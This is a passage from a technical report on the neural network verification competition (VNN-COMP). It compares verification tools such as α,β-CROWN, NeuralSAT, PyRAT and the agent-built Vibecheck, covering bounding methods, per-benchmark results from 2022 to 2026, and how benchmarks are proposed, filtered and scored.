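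The developers say that clipping reduced both the problem size and the running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a third-party leaderboard and a weak source, has more detailed figures for a benchmark of this kind. With the strongest form of clipping, the number of cases fell from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each remaining case took about twenty times as long on average. Both versions proved the same 40 properties.

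For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, which starts from tight bounds computed by α-CROWN. α,β-CROWN's advantage over other tools is largest on image classifiers with thousands of free inputs and on networks with unusual functions. In 2024 it settled 174 of the 200 TinyImageNet instances, while PyRAT settled 79.

### Conflict-driven search, zonotopes and star sets

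NeuralSAT adapts a method used by programs that solve logical formulas. It represents the state of each ReLU neuron as a logical variable, true for active and false for inactive, and searches for an assignment that allows a counterexample. Each time it chooses a value for a variable, a second component computes bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible.

In the example, NeuralSAT might first assume that the first neuron is inactive. Then y = 0 and there can be no counterexample, which is called a conflict. The tool therefore records that the first neuron must be active. With that neuron active, y ≤ 0.5, so the search ends.

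In a large network, a conflict often involves only a few of the choices made so far. Recording those choices prevents the tool from repeating the same combination in other parts of the search. BICCOS stores similar information in its cuts, which are inequalities.

NeuralSAT works well on ReLU networks, including fairly large image classifiers. It proved 95 of the TinyImageNet properties in 2024, twice as many as PyRAT. It settled only 11 instances on the vision transformers, whose attention layers are not made of ReLU neurons, while α,β-CROWN settled 84. Its developers say it runs on all benchmarks without tuning.

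PyRAT and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, enclose the possible values of each layer in a zonotope. This is a symmetric shape given by a centre and a number of error terms, each of which varies between −1 and 1. Here the input is x = e₁. A ReLU neuron with an uncertain sign adds a new error term:

a = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂

b = 0.0625 + 0.25e₁ + 0.1875e₃

y = a − b = 0.1875 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.1875e₃

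The largest possible value of y is 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.875. This is tighter than the interval bound of 1 because both neurons share the term e₁, half of which cancels in the subtraction. It is looser than the 0.75 from optimised slopes because a zonotope must be symmetric and so encloses more false points around each ReLU.

When the zonotope is too loose, PyRAT splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones. It supports many types of layers and does best on networks with few inputs. In 2024 it shared first place on the image generators with five inputs and on the lattice networks with two inputs.

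In 2024 CORA relied mainly on polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved and non-convex shapes. It did well on fully connected networks with few free inputs but settled only two TinyImageNet instances. By 2025 it had risen to fourth place and switched to ordinary zonotopes, processing many of them at once on the GPU and splitting inputs and neurons together. It also narrows the search by repeatedly enclosing the set of inputs that could violate the property.

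nnenum, from Stony Brook University, and NNV use star sets. A star set is also a centre plus a combination of directions, but arbitrary linear inequalities can restrict the coefficients. It can therefore represent the result of a ReLU exactly, by cutting the set in two where the neuron switches. In the example, the first neuron cuts [−1, 1] at 0 and the second cuts the right half at 0.5. The result is three pieces, one for each straight part of the graph, and the exact maximum is 0.5. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of unstable neurons, and the tool has to solve linear programs to find the limits of each piece. Both tools therefore try cheaper approximations first and use exact sets only when those fail.

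Star sets work best when the allowed inputs split into few pieces. nnenum, which uses star sets, was the only tool with a full score on ACAS Xu in 2023. The method can also work on large networks, as nnenum came second in 2024 on VGGNet16, where some properties let only a few pixels change. NNV, which also uses star sets, settled all 62 instances on the small convolutional networks for aircraft maintenance in 2024, but it proved no properties of the lattice networks.

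The table compares the methods on the two-neuron example.

| Method | Limit on y | Proves y ≤ 0.6 without a split |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | no |
| Zonotope | 0.875 | no |
| Linear bounds with the best slope | 0.75 | no |
| Linear bounds with one cut | 0.5 | yes |
| Linear bounds with clipping | 0.6 | yes |
| Exact star sets | 0.5 | no, needs three pieces |

A tighter method does not always win, because it may take longer per case.

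Marabou, which came second in 2023, belongs to an older line of work by Katz, Barrett and others. Marabou represents the network and the property as a system of constraints. It combines optimisation with splitting the problem into cases, which it distributes over many processor cores. It covered nine of the ten benchmarks in 2023, which raised its total score. It did not take part in 2025 or 2026.

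### How far the tools complement one another

A ranking does not show whether a weaker tool can solve instances that the winner cannot. Two measures from the study of algorithm portfolios address this. The marginal contribution of a tool is the number of instances that a group of tools can solve only with it. The Shapley value is the average number of solved instances a tool adds when it joins the group, taken over all the orders in which the tools could join.

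Two benchmarks from 2024 show how marginal contribution and Shapley value differ when only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT are compared. On the controller stability benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled all 40 instances and PyRAT settled 15 of them, so PyRAT's marginal contribution is 0 and α,β-CROWN's is 25. The Shapley value averages what a tool adds when it comes first and when it comes second. PyRAT adds 15 or 0, an average of 7.5, and α,β-CROWN adds 40 or 25, an average of 32.5. On the Collins Aerospace benchmark, both tools found the same six violations. Each has a marginal contribution of 0, because the other found all six, but a Shapley value of 3.

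In the regular track of 2024, α,β-CROWN solved 2,285 of 2,387 instances, so all the other tools together can have solved at most 102 that it missed, or 4 percent of the total. In 2026, they can have added at most 209 of 3,373 instances, or 6 percent.

A specialised tool may settle no more instances than general-purpose ones. FastBATLLNN, which took part in 2023, handles only lattice networks. It uses their structure to verify them in time polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed. It settled all 32 instances of its benchmark, but so did α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

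The tools differ more in how many proofs they complete than in how many counterexamples they find. In 2025 PyRAT found 94 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but completed only 72 percent as many proofs. CORA found 87 percent as many counterexamples and completed 62 percent as many proofs. This pattern is consistent with any tool being able to run a good search for counterexamples, while proofs depend on the quality of the tool's bounds and how many cases it can check in time.

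These comparisons probably understate how useful a mixture of tools would be elsewhere. Teams can adjust their tools to the competition's benchmarks, while a user with a new network may not know the right settings. The organisers have also given no bonus for speed since 2023, so the scores don't show it. On one typical ACAS Xu property in 2024, nnenum finished in 1.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 9.9, including about seven seconds to start the program. For checking thousands of small properties, nnenum could be the better choice despite its lower rank.

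### Vibecheck and the 2026 test of convergence

The organisers concluded in their 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports, using the same sentence each time, that the best tools "seem to converge to GPU-enabled linear bound propagation methods" with branch and bound. In 2023 this described the winner but not the tools in second and third place, which ran without a GPU and used other methods. The case was stronger by 2025, when NeuralSAT was second and CORA had switched to processing many cases at once on a GPU. The tools now share mainly the procedure of bounding and splitting large batches of cases, but they still differ in how they represent sets and choose splits.

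If the shared design explains most of the success, a new tool built on it should quickly come close to the top. Vibecheck did so in the 2026 edition, which provided a partial test of this explanation. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the tool in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and a language model writes the code. Bak, one of the competition's organisers, described the process in a July 2026 post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

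Vibecheck combines bound propagation, slopes optimised as in α-CROWN, zonotopes, star sets and a mixed integer solver with a branch-and-bound program that runs on the GPU. In the regular track it settled 3,108 instances, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. Its counts of proofs and of violations were each 98 percent of α,β-CROWN's. In the extended track it scored 574.0 points to α,β-CROWN's 600.0.

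Wehbe and Bak also work on nnenum, which came eleventh with 489.3 points. It entered about half as many benchmarks and runs without a GPU, so the comparison is not quite fair. Two months of work with a programming agent still produced a far more competitive tool than several years of development on nnenum.

Bright, another newcomer, from the University of Kent, reimplements published methods for bound propagation on the GPU and adds branch and bound. It entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks and finished seventh, but it averaged 91 points on those 11, compared with 95 for Vibecheck and 98 for α,β-CROWN over all 24. Bright's team chose which benchmarks to enter, which probably raised its average.

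ACT, from the University of New South Wales, also splits cases in parallel on a GPU and averaged 54 points on 12 benchmarks. Agate, an unfinished tool with simple interval bounds, scored zero, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. A tool that uses a GPU and branch and bound evidently also needs good bounds and careful engineering to score well.

Vibecheck's result suggests that people can now rebuild the leading design quickly. It is weaker evidence that teams arrive at that design independently, because α,β-CROWN's methods are published and its code is public, so both the developers and the language model could draw on them. Ladner and colleagues do not say how much of Vibecheck's branch-and-bound program is original, and its developers describe that part only as "maybe new".

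## Share of instances solved in 2025, from the largest networks to the smallest

In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 3,181 of the competition's 3,448 instances, or 92 percent. It solved every instance in the four benchmarks with the largest networks and the five with the smallest. Most of the instances it failed to solve involve image networks with between 68,000 and 3.8 million parameters.

The counts in the table below come from the appendix of Kaulen and colleagues, under the stricter check of counterexamples. An entry such as 17 + 1 means 17 properties proved and 1 violated. The last column gives the best other tool with no known error on that benchmark. It leaves out SobolBox, which samples inputs and therefore proves nothing, and NNV's doubtful counts on CIFAR-100 and YOLO. Only six benchmark descriptions state a time limit. For the rest, the table gives the highest average limit the rules permit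 (marked ≤), since the limits for all instances in a benchmark may total at most six hours.

| Benchmark | Parameters, largest network | Inputs that vary | Time limit (s) | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Share solved | Next best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 1–150,528 | ≤ 1,200 | 18 | 17 + 1 | 100% | nnenum 14 + 1 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 68 million | 5 | ≤ 1,029 | 21 | 9 + 12 | 100% | PyRAT, NeuralSAT 9 + 12 |
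| TLL (lattice networks) | 67 million | 2 | ≤ 675 | 32 | 15 + 17 | 100% | PyRAT, NeuralSAT, CORA 15 + 17 |
| NN4Sys (databases) | 37 million | 1–308 | ≤ 111 | 194 | 194 + 0 | 100% | NeuralSAT 120 + 0 |
| MetaRoom | 7.4 million | 5,376 | ≤ 216 | 100 | 94 + 5 | 99% | NeuralSAT 94 + 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 200 | 100 + 29 | 64.5% | PyRAT 61 + 25 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 | 200 | 137 + 38 | 87.5% | PyRAT 68 + 35 |
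| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | ≤ 3,600 | 6 | 0 + 6 | 100% | PyRAT 0 + 6 |
| Traffic signs | 1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 | 45 | 0 + 43 | 95.6% | none |
| SoundnessBench | 1.7 million | 12,000 | ≤ 432 | 50 | 0 + 50 | 100% | none |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 1.5 million | 4,000 | ≤ 144 | 150 | 131 + 19 | 100% | NeuralSAT 127 + 19 |
| CORA | 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | ≤ 120 | 180 | 22 + 131 | 85% | NeuralSAT 21 + 131 |
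| Distribution shift | 855,000 | 8 | ≤ 300 | 72 | 65 + 7 | 100% | NeuralSAT, CORA 65 + 7 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 680,000 | 22–402 | ≤ 313 | 69 | 58 + 5 | 91.3% | PyRAT 36 + 3 |
| ReluSplitter | 625,000 | 5–3,072 | ≤ 98 | 220 | 151 + 20 | 77.7% | PyRAT 61 + 16 |
| Aircraft maintenance | 262,000 | 2–200 | ≤ 348 | 62 | 39 + 23 | 100% | five tools 39 + 23 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | ≤ 360 | 60 | 59 + 1 | 100% | four tools 59 + 1 |
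| CCTSDB | 100,000 | 2 | ≤ 554 | 39 | 11 + 28 | 100% | PyRAT 11 + 28 |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 | 200 | 125 + 0 | 62.5% | PyRAT 83 + 0 |
| SAT ReLU | 35,000 | 2–100 | ≤ 216 | 100 | 50 + 50 | 100% | NeuralSAT, CORA 50 + 50 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 | 186 | 139 + 47 | 100% | nnenum, NeuralSAT 139 + 47 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 | 1,080 | 433 + 647 | 100% | NeuralSAT 425 + 645 |
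| Cersyve (safety certificates) | 4,000 | 2–6 | ≤ 1,800 | 12 | 6 + 6 | 100% | NeuralSAT 4 + 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU (controllers) | 275 | 6 | ≤ 270 | 80 | 68 + 12 | 100% | none |
| YOLO | not known | 8,112 | ≤ 300 | 72 | 61 + 0 | 84.7% | NeuralSAT 52 + 0 |

Grouping the benchmarks by size, without YOLO, gives a share that falls in the middle and rises again at the top:

| Largest network | Benchmarks | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
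|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million parameters | 4 | 265 | 100% |
| 1 to 10 million | 8 | 931 | 86% |
| 50,000 to 1 million | 7 | 722 | 82% |
| Under 50,000 | 5 | 1,458 | 100% |

The number of free inputs separates the solved benchmarks from the unsolved ones better than network size does. In nine benchmarks, every instance clearly has at most 100 free inputs: the image generators, the lattice networks, LinearizeNN, CCTSDB and the five with the smallest networks. Their largest networks range from 275 parameters to 68 million, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,610 of their instances. Of the 267 instances it left unsolved across all benchmarks, 212 are from image benchmarks in which every pixel may change.

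### VGGNet16 from 2022 to 2026

VGGNet16 joined the competition in 2022, with properties that let between one and about 95,000 of its input values change. The table compares that year's results, reported by Müller and colleagues, with those of 2025.

| Tool | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 + 1 | 17 + 1 |
| nnenum | 11 + 1 | 14 + 1 |
| PyRAT | did not compete | 13 + 1 |
| MN-BaB (ETH Zurich) | 5 + 1 | did not compete |
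| VeriNet (Imperial College London) | 5 + 1 | did not compete |
| NNV | did not compete | 0 + 1 |

A fifth tool in 2022, CGDTest, reported two violations but also gave four wrong answers. α,β-CROWN and nnenum each proved three more properties in 2025 than in 2022. This is only rough evidence of progress, because the organisers added properties over the whole image between those years. The benchmark was still in the competition in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues list the new tool ACT among its entrants.

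nnenum came second on this benchmark in 2022, 2024 and 2025, although it runs without a GPU. It could analyse the network only because its developer had found a way to remove the max pooling layers. The conversion uses the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and three such steps give the largest of four values. VGGNet16's first pooling layer reduces 802,816 patches of four values each, so the conversion adds about 2.4 million ReLU neurons in that layer alone.

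α,β-CROWN's 18 solved instances include every property over the whole image, but the published results do not identify the 17 it proved. Kaulen and colleagues list run times for individual instances only in the regular track, and VGGNet16 was in the extended track. The benchmark's description gives no perturbation radius either. If at least two instances let all 150,528 values change, α,β-CROWN must have proved one of them, because it found only one violation. If there is just one such instance, it may be the violated one.

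The easiest properties in the benchmark change a single pixel value, and for these the size of the network matters little. VGGNet16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The first layer has 64 neurons at each of 224 × 224 positions, about 3.2 million in total, and each neuron reads a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. A changed pixel lies in the patches of at most nine positions, so it reaches at most 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 neurons. The affected area grows with each layer, and pooling makes each later position cover more of the image:

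| Layer | Positions reached, at most | Neurons reached, at most | Neurons in the layer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 × 3 | 576 | 3,211,264 | 0.02% |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5 | 1,600 | 3,211,264 | 0.05% |
| Convolution 4 | 7 × 7 | 6,272 | 1,605,632 | 0.4% |
| Convolution 7 | 10 × 10 | 25,600 | 802,816 | 3% |
| Convolution 10 | 12 × 12 | 73,728 | 401,408 | 18% |
| Convolution 13 | 13 × 13 | 86,528 | 100,352 | 86% |
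| First two fully connected layers | all | 8,192 | 8,192 | 100% |

Across all layers, the change affects at most about 419,000 of the 13.6 million neurons, or 3 percent. The others keep their original values, which a tool can compute once. Many of the affected neurons are also stable, because a small change rarely moves a neuron's input across zero.

When only one input value can vary, the allowed inputs also form a line segment. A tool can follow the segment and start a new piece wherever a neuron switches on or off. The network is linear within each piece, so checking its two ends is enough. One pass through VGGNet16 takes about 15 billion multiplications, which a modern processor completes in a second or less. The average time limit may be as high as 20 minutes.

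Another reason the parameter count is a poor guide to the number of cases here is that about 124 million of the 138 million parameters are in the three fully connected layers, which together have only 8,192 ReLU neurons.

Properties with many free inputs need much more memory, especially with star sets. In its simplest form, a star set for images stores one direction for every free input, and each direction is as large as the layer it describes. In the first layer of VGGNet16, one direction takes about 13 megabytes at four bytes per number. With 95,000 free inputs, the directions would take 1.2 terabytes, but nnenum's machine had 256 gigabytes. A tool can save space by not storing zeros in the early layers, but memory is a likely reason why nnenum did not solve three instances.

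The missing radius matters most for the properties that cover the whole image. When the α,β-CROWN team built its CIFAR-100 benchmark, it found that networks trained only to resist attacks were unverifiable at a radius of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Those networks have 3,072 inputs, and VGGNet16 has 49 times as many. If VGGNet16 has its usual weights, which were trained without regard to verification, a proof over the whole image at that radius would be surprising. Any whole-image proof in 2025 probably used a much smaller radius.

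### Large networks with few inputs

The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five free inputs. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each solved all 21 instances. In 12 of them the property is false, meaning that for some allowed input the distance estimated from the generated image falls outside the permitted range. The tools differed mainly in speed. On two of the true properties, PyRAT took about 10 seconds, including six to start the program, and NeuralSAT took about 140. Much of this difference is probably because PyRAT can split the five input ranges, while NeuralSAT searches over the states of the neurons.

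The lattice networks have two free inputs, each between −2 and 2. Five tools gave the right answer on all 32 instances. One of them was SobolBox, which reports a property as true when its search finds no violation. This method is unsound, but it worked here because a dense sample of points in two dimensions is unlikely to miss a counterexample.

No tool proved a property of the largest lattice networks, however, which have 67 million parameters, because all four instances of that size are violated. The instances cover eight network sizes, and the run times rise in steps of four instances, which suggests four per size. The largest network with a proof is one size smaller and has about 39 million parameters, if the count grows with the fourth power of the size, as the published figures for the smallest and largest networks suggest. α,β-CROWN proved that property in 12 seconds, half of which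 was start-up time.

nnenum proved only one of the 15 true lattice properties and NNV proved none, even though there are only two inputs. Both tools cut the input set wherever a neuron switches, and a large lattice network has about 16,000 neurons. Splitting the inputs avoids this. Dividing each side of the input square into 32 parts, for example, gives only 1,024 small squares, and a tool can bound them all in one batch.

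The NN4Sys benchmark produced the widest spread between tools. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, NeuralSAT 120, PyRAT 40, nnenum 22 and NNV 17. The networks look up database records, estimate how many records a query will return, and choose the quality of a video stream. A property of a lookup network specifies an output interval for each input interval in a collection, and the tool has to prove that all of these output intervals hold within one time limit. Other properties compare the network's outputs on two different inputs, for example to show that a larger input gives a larger output. The number of separate proofs and the unusual network structure probably contributed more to the spread than the 37 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team also helped design the benchmark, which may have given its tool an advantage.

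### Benchmarks solved without a single proof

α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved all six instances on the Collins Aerospace network, which has 1.2 million input values, by finding a counterexample to each. The benchmark's solved share is therefore 100 percent, but no tool in the 2025 competition proved a property over an input of this size.

Counterexamples tend to be easier to find when a network has many inputs, because small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. A gradient gives the right direction for all the inputs at once, so the search needs only a few passes through the network. A proof has to show that no combination of these changes is enough to produce a counterexample.

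The traffic-sign benchmark has a similar result. Its proposers chose three images for each of three networks and let every pixel value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, which gives 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 and left two unsolved, and no other tool has results. SoundnessBench contains 50 instances, and its designers planted counterexamples in all of them. Together, the three benchmarks add 99 solved instances to α,β-CROWN's total, all of them solved by finding counterexamples.

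### Image networks with every pixel free

The solved share also hides differences between the remaining image benchmarks. On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 153 instances, or 85 percent, but 131 of those results were counterexamples. A better measure of a tool's ability to prove properties is the share it proved of the instances without a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters, largest network | Inputs that vary | Instances with no counterexample from α,β-CROWN | Proved | Share proved |
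|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 49 | 22 | 45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 3,072 | 171 | 100 | 58% |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 62.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 162 | 137 | 85% |
| YOLO | not known | 8,112 | 72 | 61 | 85% |
| MetaRoom | 7.4 million | 5,376 | 95 | 94 | 99% |

MetaRoom has the largest networks of known size in this table and the highest share of proofs. Its properties describe a camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The proposers calculated each pixel's range during the movement and let all 5,376 values vary independently within those ranges. Most of the ranges are presumably tiny, so bounds stay tight even through a network with 7.4 million parameters.

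CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet make a closer comparison. The same team proposed both, with the same radius of 1/255, the same limit of 100 seconds and similar rules for leaving out easy images. TinyImageNet has three times as many free inputs as CIFAR-100, but α,β-CROWN proved a much larger share of TinyImageNet's properties.

Training may be part of the reason. Müller and colleagues describe a mixture of two training objectives, one for resisting attacks and one for keeping the computed bounds tight. The bounds objective had a weight of 0.99 for the TinyImageNet network and the larger CIFAR-100 network, but 0.95 for the smaller CIFAR-100 network. Using only the bounds objective made networks less accurate and too easy to verify to be useful in a competition. Even with the mixture, the TinyImageNet network classifies only 35 percent of test images correctly, and the two CIFAR-100 networks 53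 and 55 percent.

Most of α,β-CROWN's proofs on TinyImageNet took less than 25 seconds, a quarter of the time limit. Only a handful took more than a minute, so a moderately longer limit would probably have added few proofs. In branch and bound, typically either the bounds become tight enough after a modest number of splits, or the number of cases grows faster than the tool can process them.

Results on these two benchmarks varied widely by tool. NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT, with 87 on CIFAR-100 and 116 on TinyImageNet, but it also gave five wrong answers. CORA found 15 counterexamples and proved no properties on either benchmark, although it ran on the same type of GPU machine as α,β-CROWN.

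The vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters, have the lowest solved share in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 properties, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. No tool found a counterexample. This was expected because the proposers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded.

Attention is the main new difficulty in these networks. One transformer divides its image into 4 patches and the other into 16. Each attention head compares every patch with every patch, including itself, so it makes 16 comparisons per layer in the first transformer and 256 in the second. Each comparison multiplies two values that both depend on the input.

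Products are hard to bound. If u and v each range from −1 to 1, the tightest linear bounds on uv over that range allow any value from −1 to 1 at u = v = 0, where the product is 0. Splitting the range of u in half reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.5. As with a sigmoid, further splits narrow the gap but never close it. Softmax, which follows the comparisons, adds exponentials and a division. The parameter count reflects none of this, because the comparisons have no parameters.

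### Networks with fewer than 50,000 parameters

The properties in the ACAS Xu benchmark originally took between seconds and days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2025 α,β-CROWN, nnenum and NeuralSAT each solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds. α,β-CROWN typically took seven to nine seconds, including six for start-up. PyRAT solved 185 instances, CORA solved 183 and NNV solved 110.

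The safeNLP networks are even smaller, with about 4,000 parameters and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. The tools must determine whether small changes to a sentence, represented by 30 numbers, can alter its class. α,β-CROWN proved all 433 true properties within 20 seconds each. nnenum proved 340, CORA 338, PyRAT 331 and NNV 172. So a strong general-purpose tool can miss about a quarter of the proofs on a network this small when time is short.

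The tools' results differed more on SAT ReLU. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 instances, while PyRAT left 41 unsolved, nnenum 56 and NNV 82. Most of the instances PyRAT and nnenum missed were proofs, of which each tool completed only 9 out of 50.

The construction of these networks explains why bounds help so little. Each instance starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". One simple way to turn this clause into a neuron is

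t = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

If every variable is 0 or 1, then t is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. A counterexample is an input for which every clause is true. But the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so the network needs a second part to rule out the values in between. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) does this because it is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

If every variable is set to 1/2, any clause with three terms gives t = ReLU(−1/2) = 0, so the whole formula appears to be true. Only the second part of the network rules this point out. But the best linear lower bound on x − ReLU(2x − 1) over [0, 1] is 0, so linear bounds cannot distinguish 1/2 from a permitted value. Before the first split, they exclude nothing, whatever the formula. The tool has to search through combinations of values, much as a SAT solver does.

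NeuralSAT is built for this kind of search. α,β-CROWN can pass small networks to a mixed-integer solver, and it often needed less than a second beyond its start-up time. CORA's full score shows that zonotopes can work as well if the tool splits effectively. PyRAT also uses zonotopes but completed only 9 proofs.

PyRAT had more difficulty with the Cersyve benchmark than with MetaRoom, although Cersyve's networks are much smaller. They have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs, and PyRAT proved two of the six true properties. MetaRoom's networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs, and PyRAT proved at least 95 properties. A Cersyve property covers every state a control system can be in, while a MetaRoom property covers a barely visible camera movement.

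### Why one year's results cannot isolate a cause

The benchmarks differ in network size, number of free inputs, radius, training, layer type and time limit. VGGNet16 and the vision transformers differ in all of these except possibly the time limit. The higher solved share on VGGNet16 therefore doesn't show how results would change if a vision transformer were larger or if VGGNet16 were tested at the transformers' radius.

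Benchmark proposers also adjust the difficulty to suit the network. The vision transformers are small because their proposers expected larger ones to be too hard. The power grid team changed the size of the perturbations and the permitted violations until a simple attack no longer found counterexamples. If proposers generally pair large networks with easier properties, the share of instances solved can stay level across sizes even when a given property is harder to verify on a larger network.

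The largest networks also have few instances, so each one affects the percentage solved more. One instance accounts for 5.6 percentage points on VGGNet16 and 16.7 on the aerospace benchmark, compared with 0.5 on CIFAR-100. If α,β-CROWN had failed on two more VGGNet16 instances, its share there would have been 89 percent, close to its result on TinyImageNet.

A test of size alone would need networks with the same data, training, layers, properties and time limit but different widths. The two CIFAR-100 networks come fairly close, with the same radius and time limit and nearly the same number of layers. But their training weights were different, 0.95 and 0.99, so a difference between their results could come from size or training.

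## How instances are chosen, timed and scored

Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its networks, training method, properties, perturbation radius and time limits, and so decides most of its difficulty. The rules cap the total running time, require instances to be drawn at random and let participants vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking.

### From proposal to ranking

In 2021 each competing team could propose one benchmark. In 2022 each team could submit or endorse two, according to the three-year review by Brix and colleagues. Endorsement let companies propose problems without entering a tool. Kaulen and colleagues mention no limit per team for 2025. Many benchmarks return year after year, so a team that proposes regularly accumulates them.

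A script draws new random instances for the final run, so the proposer does not choose the exact ones. The organisers encouraged proposers to supply such a script in 2021 and made it mandatory in 2022. Teams therefore prepare on one set of images and compete on another, but the networks stay the same. ACAS Xu is an exception because its instances are fixed, so every team knows them in advance.

Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, and in practice they have also tuned them for each network, using its statistics. The team behind MN-BaB, which came second in 2022, picked the tool's modes by hand for each benchmark or type of network. NNV's developers used one approach for everything in 2023, then tailored it to each benchmark in 2024. According to Ladner and colleagues, tool authors still supplied the parameters in 2026. Brix and colleagues suggest drawing random networks as well as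 random properties, which would push developers to make tools that tune themselves.

Participants have voted on benchmarks since 2024. A benchmark enters the regular track, which decides the main ranking, if at least half of the participants vote for it. One vote is enough for the extended track. Every benchmark received at least one vote in 2024 and 2025, whereas four of the 14 benchmarks in 2023 went unscored.

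A team has little reason to vote for a benchmark that its tool cannot read. In 2025, regular benchmarks had results from an average of 6.0 tools each, and extended benchmarks from 2.9. VGGNet16, the Collins Aerospace network and the vision transformers were in the extended track, so neither the largest network nor the largest input affected that year's main ranking.

### Home advantage

Kaulen and colleagues describe 22 of the 25 benchmarks in the 2025 competition. Members of competing teams proposed 12 of the 22, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven.

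| Proposer | Benchmarks in 2025 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN team | NN4Sys, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SoundnessBench, vision transformers, LSNC-ReLU, YOLO |
| Members of the nnenum team | cGAN, LinearizeNN, VGGNet16 |
| CORA team | CORA |
| A member of the NeuralSAT team and a colleague | ReluSplitter |
| Developers of tools that competed in earlier years | TLL, distribution shift |
| Others | ml4acopf, aircraft maintenance, traffic signs, safeNLP, SAT ReLU, MetaRoom, Cersyve |
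| No proposer named | ACAS Xu |
| No description | Collins Aerospace, CCTSDB, MalBeWare |

The "others" row is not entirely independent, because one of the five people who proposed MetaRoom, a 2023 benchmark, co-led the α,β-CROWN team that year.

A team might propose problems that suit its own method. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks show how this could happen. Müller and colleagues report that part of these networks' training rewarded tight bounds computed with CROWN, the basic method on which α,β-CROWN builds. Other tools that use linear bounds also benefit, but a tool that uses a different kind of bound may not.

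PyRAT's results are consistent with this concern. PyRAT solved 43 percent as many instances as α,β-CROWN on the α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks, and 86 percent as many on the other 18. PyRAT has no results on two of the seven, and excluding those two raises the 43 percent to 51 percent.

However, these benchmarks are also harder for the team's own tool. α,β-CROWN solved 82 percent of their instances, compared with 97 percent of the instances in other benchmarks. The team seems to propose problems near the limit of what its tool can do, where weaker tools naturally fall further behind.

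Four of the seven suspect benchmarks were in the regular track. Without them, α,β-CROWN would still have come first under the stricter check of counterexamples, with 1,199 of 1,200 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,178 and PyRAT with 1,104. Its lead over NeuralSAT would have fallen from 137 points to 21, so these four benchmarks account for most of the winning margin.

Other teams gained little from the benchmarks they proposed. CORA came fourth on the CORA benchmark, and nnenum came fifth of six on cGAN. NeuralSAT has no result on ReluSplitter. In 2022 FastBATLLNN scored the full 100 points on the lattice benchmark, which its developer had proposed, but it entered no other benchmark and finished ninth of eleven overall. The organisers, Brix and colleagues, encourage developers of specialised tools to submit a benchmark that shows what their tool is good at.

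The vote is a partial safeguard. It sent three of the α,β-CROWN team's benchmarks to the extended track, including LSNC-ReLU, on which only α,β-CROWN has a result. Redrawing the instances protects against a lucky or hand-picked set of images but does not affect the choice of network or radius. Competing teams can also ask a proposer for changes while they adapt their tools.

Some organisers have a stake in the results. Six of the eleven people who signed the 2025 report belong to competing teams, though none belongs to α,β-CROWN's. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the totals.

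### Filtering out the easy instances

For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removes every image on which CROWN alone, without optimised slopes or splits, proves the property. In the 2025 version it keeps some images with known counterexamples, about 18 percent of the total, to expose tools that report false properties as proved. For the vision transformers it applies a similar filter and also removes images for which a PGD attack finds a counterexample. The attack runs 1,000 times per image, with 100 steps per run.

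The organisers want instances that show differences between the tools. Brix and colleagues advise proposers to choose tasks "not so hard that none of the instances can be solved", but not so easy that every tool solves them all. An instance that all tools solve adds the same number of points to every total, and one that none can solve adds nothing.

Filtering changes what the share of instances solved means. In an example with invented numbers, each network comes with 100 images that it classifies correctly and that no attack breaks, and each tool proves everything the basic method proves.

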